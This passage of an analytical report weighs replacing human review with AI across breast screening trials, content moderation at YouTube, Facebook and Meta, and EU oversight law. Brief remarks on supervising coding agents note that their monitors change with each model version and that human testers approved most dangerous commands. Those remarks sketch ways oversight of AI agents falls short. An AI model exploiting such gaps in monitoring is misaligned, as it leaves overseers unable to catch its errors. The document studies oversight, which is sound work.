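The AI strategy cleared 19,917 examinations and left 11,384 for radiologists, which reduced the number of readings by 63.6 per cent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent of women, so the strategy failed a non-inferiority test that allowed an increase of 5 per cent. The AI strategy would have recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers.

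A greater readiness to recall women probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Recalling women on weaker suspicion would normally lower the share of recalled women who had cancer, but that share stayed at 13.2 per cent.

People had also read the images the software cleared, so the researchers could look for cancers among them. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports 11, or about one in 1,800 cleared examinations, compared with about one wrongly cleared flag in 1,100 for the filter in the worked example. Most of the 11 cancers were subtle. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) adds that only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer in 91 per cent of these cases, which fits ten of the 11. The software therefore mostly missed cancers that people also tend to miss, which is the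 least damaging pattern for a filter.

The true number of cancers among the cleared images is probably higher than 11, because that count includes only those that double reading caught. The researchers have not reported interval cancers, and OncoDaily describes them as not assessable in this design. When only one strategy found a cancer, doctors diagnosed the woman at once, so nobody can observe how many interval cancers would have occurred under the AI strategy alone. Later diagnoses could still reveal cancers that both strategies missed.

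*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, gives a more favourable estimate for another AI system. The 70 per cent of examinations with the lowest AI scores contained 1.8 per cent of the cancers detected at screening. In AITIC, the cleared images contained 5.6 per cent of the cancers that double reading detected. The Norwegian figure also leaves out cancers that the human readers missed.

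### Removing readings and helping readers

The AITIC figures make it possible to separate the losses from unread images from the changes in the images people still read.

| | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Found by ordinary double reading | 198 |
| Lost because the software cleared the image | −11 |
| Lost in images that radiologists read with AI help | −13 |
| Gained in images that radiologists read with AI help | +54 |
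| Found by the AI strategy | 228 |

Ordinary double reading found 187 cancers in the images that the software passed to radiologists. Radiologists using the AI strategy needed to find 198 in those images to make up for the cancers missed in the images the software cleared, and they found 228. Without any improvement in reading, the strategy would have missed 11 more cancers than ordinary screening. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, compares 11 cancers missed with AI with 54 missed without it, but the 11 excludes another 13 that radiologists missed while using the software. Including them brings the total missed with AI to 24.

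The balance was much closer for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a partly three-dimensional picture. Tomosynthesis made up less than half of all examinations but accounted for nine of the 11 cancers in cleared images. Detection stayed about the same with tomosynthesis and rose by 1.6 per 1,000 with ordinary digital mammography, so almost all of the average improvement came from digital mammography.

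Even the gain of 54 has more than one possible cause. The software marked suspicious areas, but sorting had also made cancer more common in the images radiologists read, at about 21 per 1,000 compared with 8 per 1,000 overall, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Two readings of the same image would also differ somewhat by chance. MASAI cannot separate the effects either, because no group had one reader without AI or two readers with AI on every image. A trial with all four combinations of one or two readers, with or without AI, could do so.

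Other studies tested only one of these changes. In Dahlblom's Swedish simulation, which Sossavi and colleagues include in their review, software cleared about half of a set of tomosynthesis images and readers assessed the rest without its help. Detection fell from 8.6 to 8.2 per 1,000. The simulation reused old human decisions, so this estimate covers only the loss from clearing images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist read each image with AI help and detection rose from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000.

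The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, also in Sossavi and colleagues' review, covered 55,581 women and compared several combinations of readers. Two radiologists detected 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women. Adding the software as a third reader raised this to 4.84, or about 19 more cancers across the study. Then removing one radiologist lowered it to 4.70, about eight fewer cancers but still more than the two radiologists detected without the software.

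The GEMINI study in Scotland (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) measured the two effects in the same programme. Software analysed the examinations of 10,889 women, but the readers did not see its results during ordinary double reading. People then reviewed 1,345 examinations that the software had found suspicious and the readers had not. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Four of those 11 had already gone to further review after the original readings, and the reviewers had decided against a recall.

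The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader with the software whenever it and one radiologist agreed that a woman needed no recall. The best version of this rule would have cut human reading by 37 per cent and still found all 106 cancers that routine screening found. Even with none of the 106 missed, the true loss could be as high as about 3 per cent, by the rule of three. Combining this rule with the extra review would have saved up to 31 per cent of readings and found 10 per cent more cancers.

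De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes radiologists read equally well whatever their workload. It also can't show whether radiologists would become less careful if they knew no second person would look. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software, though the team did the analysis in a secure workspace that kept it independent of the company.

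The studies suggest that reducing human reading by itself usually misses a few cancers, and that using AI to help people read the remaining images usually finds more than enough extra cancers to make up for this. An organisation that reduces human review without adding this help should therefore expect worse results than MASAI's or AITIC's.

### What the trials leave open

Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. These deaths take many years to appear and are rare enough that even a trial of 100,000 women may be too small to show a modest difference. Interval cancers are the best early substitute, but a screening programme could reduce them without saving many lives.

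In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial's radiologists had moderate to high experience and used one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. Most had presumably learned to read mammograms before such software was in routine use, so the trial can't show how well radiologists would perform if they had trained with it from the start.

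MASAI recruited women for 20 months, which may be too short for changes in the readers to appear. The published results include no test of how well radiologists in the AI group later read without AI, so they don't rule out the loss of unassisted skill that one of the colonoscopy studies suggested. Radiologists could also become careless with low-risk images, and in laboratory experiments wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced readers. Some such harm may have occurred during the trial, but the main results show that it didn't outweigh the benefits.

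Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the same software on the control group's images to compare readers with and without AI on images of similar risk, and to check whether AI reduces misses in high-risk images. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. Neither analysis will measure how well readers perform without AI after using it for a long time.

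### Wider use and regulators' positions

Results from routine use mostly agree with the trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women screened after AI was introduced, while the reading workload fell by a third. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomized, so differences between the women or their radiologists may account for part of the gain.

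Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported reading, according to Lund University, but Britain's National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the national breast screening programme, de Vries said in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The British EDITH trial will test AI at sites across the country. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* also mentions randomised trials in Norway and Australia.

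In March 2026 ScreenPoint Medical stated that neither Transpara's US clearance nor its European certificate covers ruling out cancer without a human reader. Transpara is approved as an aid to a physician who reads the image. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AITIC researchers themselves call for more work on the legal and safety questions of leaving images unread.

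### Which conditions carry over to other work

These results depended on several features of breast screening that much other review work lacks. No trial has directly compared breast screening with other review work, so the table is based on how each is usually organised.

| Condition in breast screening | Content moderation | Fraud checks | Supervision of coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people review each case before the change | Rare | Rare | Rare |
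| Many misses surface later | Few do, and people dispute what counts as one | Some do, when a victim complains | Some do, when damage is visible |
| The danger doesn't adapt to the checks | Absent | Absent | Doubtful, since each new model can fail in new ways |
| Cases have a standard form | Partly | Mostly | Absent |
| A decision can wait | Not for fast-spreading posts | Not for instant payments | Not for irreversible commands |
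| Further tests can settle a doubtful case | Seldom | Often, by contacting the customer | Sometimes, by rehearsing the action |

MASAI was able to reduce human readings because there was a second reader to remove. A fraud team that already gives each flag to one analyst can reduce human reviews only by leaving some flags unreviewed. AITIC is therefore the closer comparison for that team, although its evidence on safety is weaker because it has no interval cancer results.

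Interval cancers provide delayed evidence of missed tumours that has no full equivalent in other fields. A tumour that a radiologist misses usually grows until someone diagnoses it, whatever the screening programme does. When a moderator wrongly leaves up a threat, there may be no later event that anyone connects with the decision. When a coding agent introduces a subtle security flaw, the user may learn of it only if an attacker finds it.

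Tumours also don't adapt to evade the software the way fraudsters do. Even so, the GEMINI team had to pause changes to the mammography machines during the study, because earlier work suggested that such changes might affect the software's performance. The software also rejected about one examination in ten as outside its intended use, and those women gained nothing from the new system. An agent's supervisor can rarely keep conditions that steady, and a classifier that scores every action lacks the safeguard of rejecting unfamiliar cases.

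A software update can also change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same product. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of cancers detected at screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the share was about 45 per cent with both versions. MASAI and AITIC both used the older version, so even a screening programme that installs the newer one can't assume it will match their results. Companies that run coding agents may change both the agent and its monitor several times a year.

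Finally, a woman recalled by mistake in screening gets more tests before any decision about treatment. This allows radiologists to recall many healthy women for each cancer they find, though the recalls cause anxiety and some unnecessary biopsies. A bank can similarly hold a payment while it contacts the customer. If a moderation team deletes posts or closes accounts as soon as software flags them, nobody checks the flag first, so a rise in false positives like AITIC's would do more harm than in screening.

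Other organisations could copy AITIC's paired design even where they can't match its other conditions. The design requires people to keep reviewing every case, which takes a lot of work. Radiologists in Córdoba did almost 40,000 readings of cleared images to find 11 cancers, or about 3,600 readings per cancer.

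## What organisations do with the freed staff

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent their content reviewers home and left more decisions to software. Both companies published figures for the following months, which show in unusual detail what happens when most of a large review workforce is suddenly unavailable. The change was not designed as a test and had no control group, and the software was far weaker than the language models that platforms use now.

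### The pandemic of 2020

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that, with few reviewers, the company chose to let software remove videos that no person had seen. This would take down more harmless videos, but removing only what people had time to check would leave more harmful ones up. Between April and June, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, according to the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020). That was more than double the previous quarter's total, according to YouTube, and removals in child safety and violent extremism more than tripled.

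Many of the extra removals were mistakes. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the quarter before. Half of all appeals succeeded, up from one in four. Removals had only doubled, so the share of removed videos that YouTube reinstated also roughly doubled, to 1.4 per cent. The true share of mistakes was probably higher, since owners appealed fewer than 3 per cent of removals.

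YouTube had expected this. It assigned extra staff to appeals, and it did not count an unreviewed removal as a strike against the account unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It did not publish an estimate of how many dangerous videos it still missed. The extra child safety removals included dares and other innocently posted videos, so the tripling doesn't show that YouTube caught three times as many serious errors.

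Facebook's figures both rose and fell. The table combines numbers from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) with later ones from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* by Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity (Rosen, 2020).

| Posts and other items acted on in 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
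| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

While the reviewers were away, improved software more than doubled the action taken on hate speech. On Instagram, action on self-harm fell by almost four-fifths and action on child exploitation by about half. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) attributes both falls to the shortage of reviewers, on whom the company relied heavily in these areas.

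That explanation is plausible but incomplete. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen told journalists that people could not review such graphic material at home, with their families around them. Even skilled reviewers who were still working therefore could not do this job. The number of harmful posts may also have changed during the lockdowns. On Facebook itself, action on self-harm had begun to fall before the reviewers left in the last weeks of the first quarter of 2020. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports a fall from 5 million items at the end of 2019 to 1.7 million in that quarter and 911,000 in the next. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the company also revised some of its 2020 figures for this category.

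By the autumn Instagram's figures had recovered, although Rosen said review capacity was still reduced. Facebook had sped up work on software that ranked content by severity, so that reviewers saw the worst cases first whether a user or a machine had flagged them. It had also brought a few people back to the office to review graphic material. Either change could explain the recovery, and the counts don't measure what share of the harmful posts the company was finding.

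Facebook also lost some of its ability to measure its own performance. It normally estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules, but that spring it could not produce estimates for violent content or adult nudity. It could not always offer appeals either. EFF, an American digital rights group, noted that Instagram users appealed against about 8,100 removals for terrorism in the first quarter and none in the second, because they no longer had the option. Users could still register disagreement, and Facebook looked for patterns in these responses and restored some posts. YouTube also relied on software but kept people reviewing appeals, and it restored 161,000 videos at their owners' request.

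### Meta's plan for 2026

Meta, Facebook's parent company, plans to make a similar change permanent. In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement over the next few years, while people would keep the most complex and high-impact decisions (Meta, 2026). It also said it would rely less on the outside contractors that employ many of its reviewers. It promised to switch to AI in each area only after the new systems had consistently outperformed its existing methods.

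Some early results concern harm that reviewers were badly placed to see. Meta says one system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another detected that someone had logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile, steps that look harmless one at a time. If these results hold up, they are a gain in catching serious errors, because more reviewers working through single flags would not have found these cases.

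Meta also wants software to handle areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales. Software can apply a new rule to billions of posts within hours, but someone has to recognise the new tactic first. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes offenders buying innocent-looking advertisements that led to abuse material on other sites. The company learned of some of these advertisements from reports, worked out how the scheme operated, widened its investigation and then built automated tools to find similar ones. It also employs investigators, including former FBI staff, who trace networks of predatory accounts by hand.

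According to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models have already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company plans to pass 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's informants say the main purpose of the change is to help pay for Meta's spending on AI, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta denies this and says the reason is quality.

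Meta's main evidence is a set of tests in which the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Both figures are averages, so they could hide a rise in serious mistakes. Suppose human reviewers would make 1,000 mistakes on a batch of posts, ten of them serious. Software that made 870 mistakes, 30 of them serious, would still have made 13 per cent fewer. Meta could show whether this happened by publishing separate results for threats, child abuse and suicide. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the published accounts don't explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered, and that nobody outside the company has checked them.

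### What Meta's employees say

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who described the change as a mess. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that layoffs had cut some teams by half or two-thirds. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that some teams kept half or two-thirds of their staff, which would be a smaller cut. One employee tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed. The employees said that the software often removes legitimate posts because it misunderstands context, especially in languages other than English, and that it is now harder for users to reach a person who can reverse the decision.

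The employees are unnamed, and they may judge the system harshly because it replaced their colleagues. They may also see only the failures they handle themselves. But their account is consistent with Meta's averages, because software can do better than people overall by doing well in English and Spanish, and still do much worse in a language with few speakers.

The numbers from outside Meta are suggestive at best. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae notes that these are only the cases one organisation managed to document. Some of the removals may have been correct, and others may have had nothing to do with AI.

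Meta's own figures are mixed. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the number of false positives more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025, although the company's rate of mistakes was otherwise steady. The rise came before Meta announced its new systems in March, but the company was already testing them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) nevertheless puts the share of removals that were correct at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In the third quarter of 2025 the shares were above 90 and 87 per cent, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts*. Such figures offer little reassurance about missed violations, the article explains, because a company that removes less will usually make fewer wrongful removals, and Meta's own detection of bullying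 and harassment had fallen by 20 per cent over the preceding quarters.

Counts of what a platform caught have the same limitation. According to The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content*, Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found over 97 per cent of them before any user reported them. Both figures leave out items that nobody noticed.

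The best check on what moderation misses is Meta's estimate of how often users still see harmful content. Meta is starting to automate this too, and says future estimates will reflect its use of AI tools. Automation may allow much larger samples, but people would still have to label part of each sample independently, because the model used for measurement might miss the same posts as the model used for enforcement.

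### Contractors and TikTok

Many reviewers work for contractors rather than for the platform whose content they review, so the platform can reduce their number by ending a contract. Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*, a Vietnamese report drawing on Bloomberg and a Spanish union, describes how Meta ended its agreement with a contractor in Barcelona in 2025, affecting 2,059 staff. Meta said the decision did not reduce its capacity to moderate content. That could be true if the work moved elsewhere. Even so, a platform has little reason to retrain another firm's employees as investigators. The total effect on reviewers is also hard to trace from outside. Meta (2026) reports that its workforce fell by 15 per cent in the year to September 2026, to 66,775, but that figure covers the whole company and does not separate out moderation.

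TikTok has made similar cuts. In August 2025 it put hundreds of British trust and safety jobs at risk, planning to move work to other European offices and outside firms while using more AI. The company told critics that it was concentrating its expertise in fewer places to make moderation faster and more effective, and that automated systems already took down over 85 per cent of the content it removed for breaking its rules. This figure, too, excludes content that TikTok failed to remove. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, challenged the company over the risk to users, but her challenge does not establish that safety got worse.

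On 4 June 2026, the independent Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's content decisions, recommended that the company give clearer explanations when it disables an account and make appeals more effective, with human review of difficult cases. The recommendations concern wrongful enforcement and do not settle whether the staff cuts led to more missed threats.

### Has redeployment worked anywhere?

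It is hard to find public evidence of an employer that moved its reviewers to other oversight work and then measured serious errors. YouTube said in 2020 that it was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most impact, but it published no results for those areas. Facebook's recovery that autumn comes closest, because the company concentrated scarce reviewers on severe content and reported figures afterwards. But staff were also returning and the software had improved, so it is impossible to say how much of the recovery came from the new priorities.

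An employer could usefully record how many serious errors each kind of work uncovers per hour, with the monthly worked example as a rough standard. In that example, reviewers caught about six serious errors per 100 hours with the full queue and about 18 with the filtered one. Auditing the flags that the filter had cleared would uncover about 0.6 per 100 hours.

Redeployment isn't automatically a good use of reviewers' time. Six people who spent the 1,000 freed hours on investigations would have to uncover nearly 60 serious errors a month between them to match what the old queue caught. That might be easy if one investigation exposed a network of 200 fraudulent accounts, but impossible if the errors were unrelated. Redeployed staff may also prevent errors without catching any, for example by finding the faulty rule behind a whole class of misses, so the employer should count those repairs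 separately.

### What leaves with the staff

Even if redeployed reviewers caught few errors directly, an organisation that dismissed them would lose things the monthly figures don't measure, including their skill. That skill can fade through lack of practice if they stay, but dismissing them can remove it in a day.

Knowledge of languages and local events is the clearest example. A reviewer may know that a nickname refers to an ethnic group, or that a phrase became a threat after last month's riot. New America's *Meta's Missteps* describes moderation outside English as a chronic challenge for the company, so the problem predates the new systems, and human reviewers did not solve it. Meta says its newer AI covers languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. But a system can cover a language without judging content in it well, and the company needs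 fluent people to test how well it does.

Experienced staff also remember past cases. They may recall that a similar wave of accounts turned out to be a school project, or that an earlier version of the filter failed in the same way. Good records can preserve some of this knowledge, and a language model can search them quickly. But reviewers rarely write down why a case felt wrong, so the model usually can't find the reason.

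Freed staff can also serve as spare capacity. In the worked example, the filtered queue needs four of the original ten reviewers. If the filter breaks and the organisation has to review all 20,000 monthly flags again, it would need the other six back.

| | Six reviewers redeployed | Six reviewers dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers available | 10 | 4 |
| Flags they can review in a month | 20,000 | 8,000 |
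| Flags left waiting | 0 | 12,000 |
| Serious errors among the waiting flags | 0 | 96 |

At the old detection rate of 60 per cent, reviewers would have caught about 58 of those 96 errors. If hiring and training replacements takes three months, the backlog grows to 36,000 flags. The calculation assumes that the redeployed staff can drop everything else. Having staff may also not be enough. In 2020, Facebook still employed its reviewers, but they had no suitable place to work. Spare capacity costs money even in months when nothing goes wrong, so an organisation should compare that cost with the harm a long backlog could do. For mistaken refunds, the harm may be too small to justify the cost.

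Appeals also need staff. An appeal often brings information the first decision lacked, such as the purpose of a video, and YouTube's reversal of half its appealed removals suggests that appeals can correct many mistakes. They can also supply cases for an audit. Appeals tend to increase when a company automates, as they did at YouTube, so a company that cuts its reviewers and appeals staff together may be unable to handle the complaints about the new system.

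Finally, human decisions train the software. YouTube says human review is necessary to train its machine learning systems and improves their accuracy over time, and that each quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software had flagged. According to The Decoder, Meta's language models also learn from past decisions by human reviewers. Old decisions remain useful for a while, but rules and slang change. If the company uses the model's own decisions in place of new human ones, later versions may inherit its mistakes. Meta has also told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation, and it especially needs people who can judge the new model's answers during that change.

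There are still good reasons to move some reviewers off the old queue. Training a model requires varied, careful labels, which tired reviewers clicking through false positives may not provide. Moderation can also harm reviewers who spend their days looking at violence and abuse. Meta has a good argument that technology is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content, but the argument would be stronger if the company published what happened to the reviewers who no longer do this work.

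### The duty of oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The companies that build these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

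Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor the systems, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use of any system they have reason to think presents a serious risk.

These duties, originally due to take effect in August 2026, do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

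The two articles do not specify how many overseers an organisation needs or require a person to check every decision. A bank could cut its reviewers from ten to four and still comply, provided the four were competent, trained and free to overrule the system. Compliance becomes harder if the bank dismisses its most experienced reviewers. Much of the work discussed here also falls outside these duties. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit, and its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation or coding agents.

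The EU's Digital Services Act, which already applies, places separate obligations on platforms. When users complain about a moderation decision, qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. Users can contest a decision to leave up a post they reported as well as a decision to remove their own. The largest platforms must also publish how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, so if a company dismissed its only Maltese-language or Estonian-language reviewers, its figures would show it.

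### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people behave. The policies rely on overseers to tell good algorithmic advice from bad and correct errors. Green concludes that people mostly can't do this reliably. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a flawed system look safe and takes the blame for failures that are the responsibility of the agency and its supplier.

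Much of the evidence from reviewers supports him. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and physicians who had trained for 20 hours still did worse when ChatGPT gave them seriously wrong advice. Article 14 asks overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't protect people very well. The objection is weaker where the task and the information suit the reviewer. Intensive care doctors prescribed fewer dangerous drug combinations after researchers limited the alerts, and radiologists found more cancers with AI help.

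Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would have it justify the decision and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works, and he would put both to public review. He does not propose letting algorithms run alone, but he would put the burden of proof on the organisation. A company bound by such a rule could not cite a trained reviewer as a safeguard until it had measured what share of serious errors that reviewer caught.

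One reply to Green is that human review has purposes other than catching errors. Someone who loses an account or a loan may want to provide information the system could not have had, hear a reason and have a particular person answer for the result. European data protection law reflects this by giving people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions and a right to contest them. An official who is poor at spotting errors in a long queue may still judge a single case well after hearing from the person concerned.

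The reply is persuasive about appeals, but it doesn't justify routine checking. A reviewer who dismisses 96 flags a day without hearing from anyone gives the people affected neither an explanation nor a chance to object. The reply also depends on there being enough staff to respond to appeals. Of the 296 cases Repro Uncensored collected in which users were known to have appealed, 98 had a documented response, and Infobae notes that nobody knows whether a person wrote those responses.
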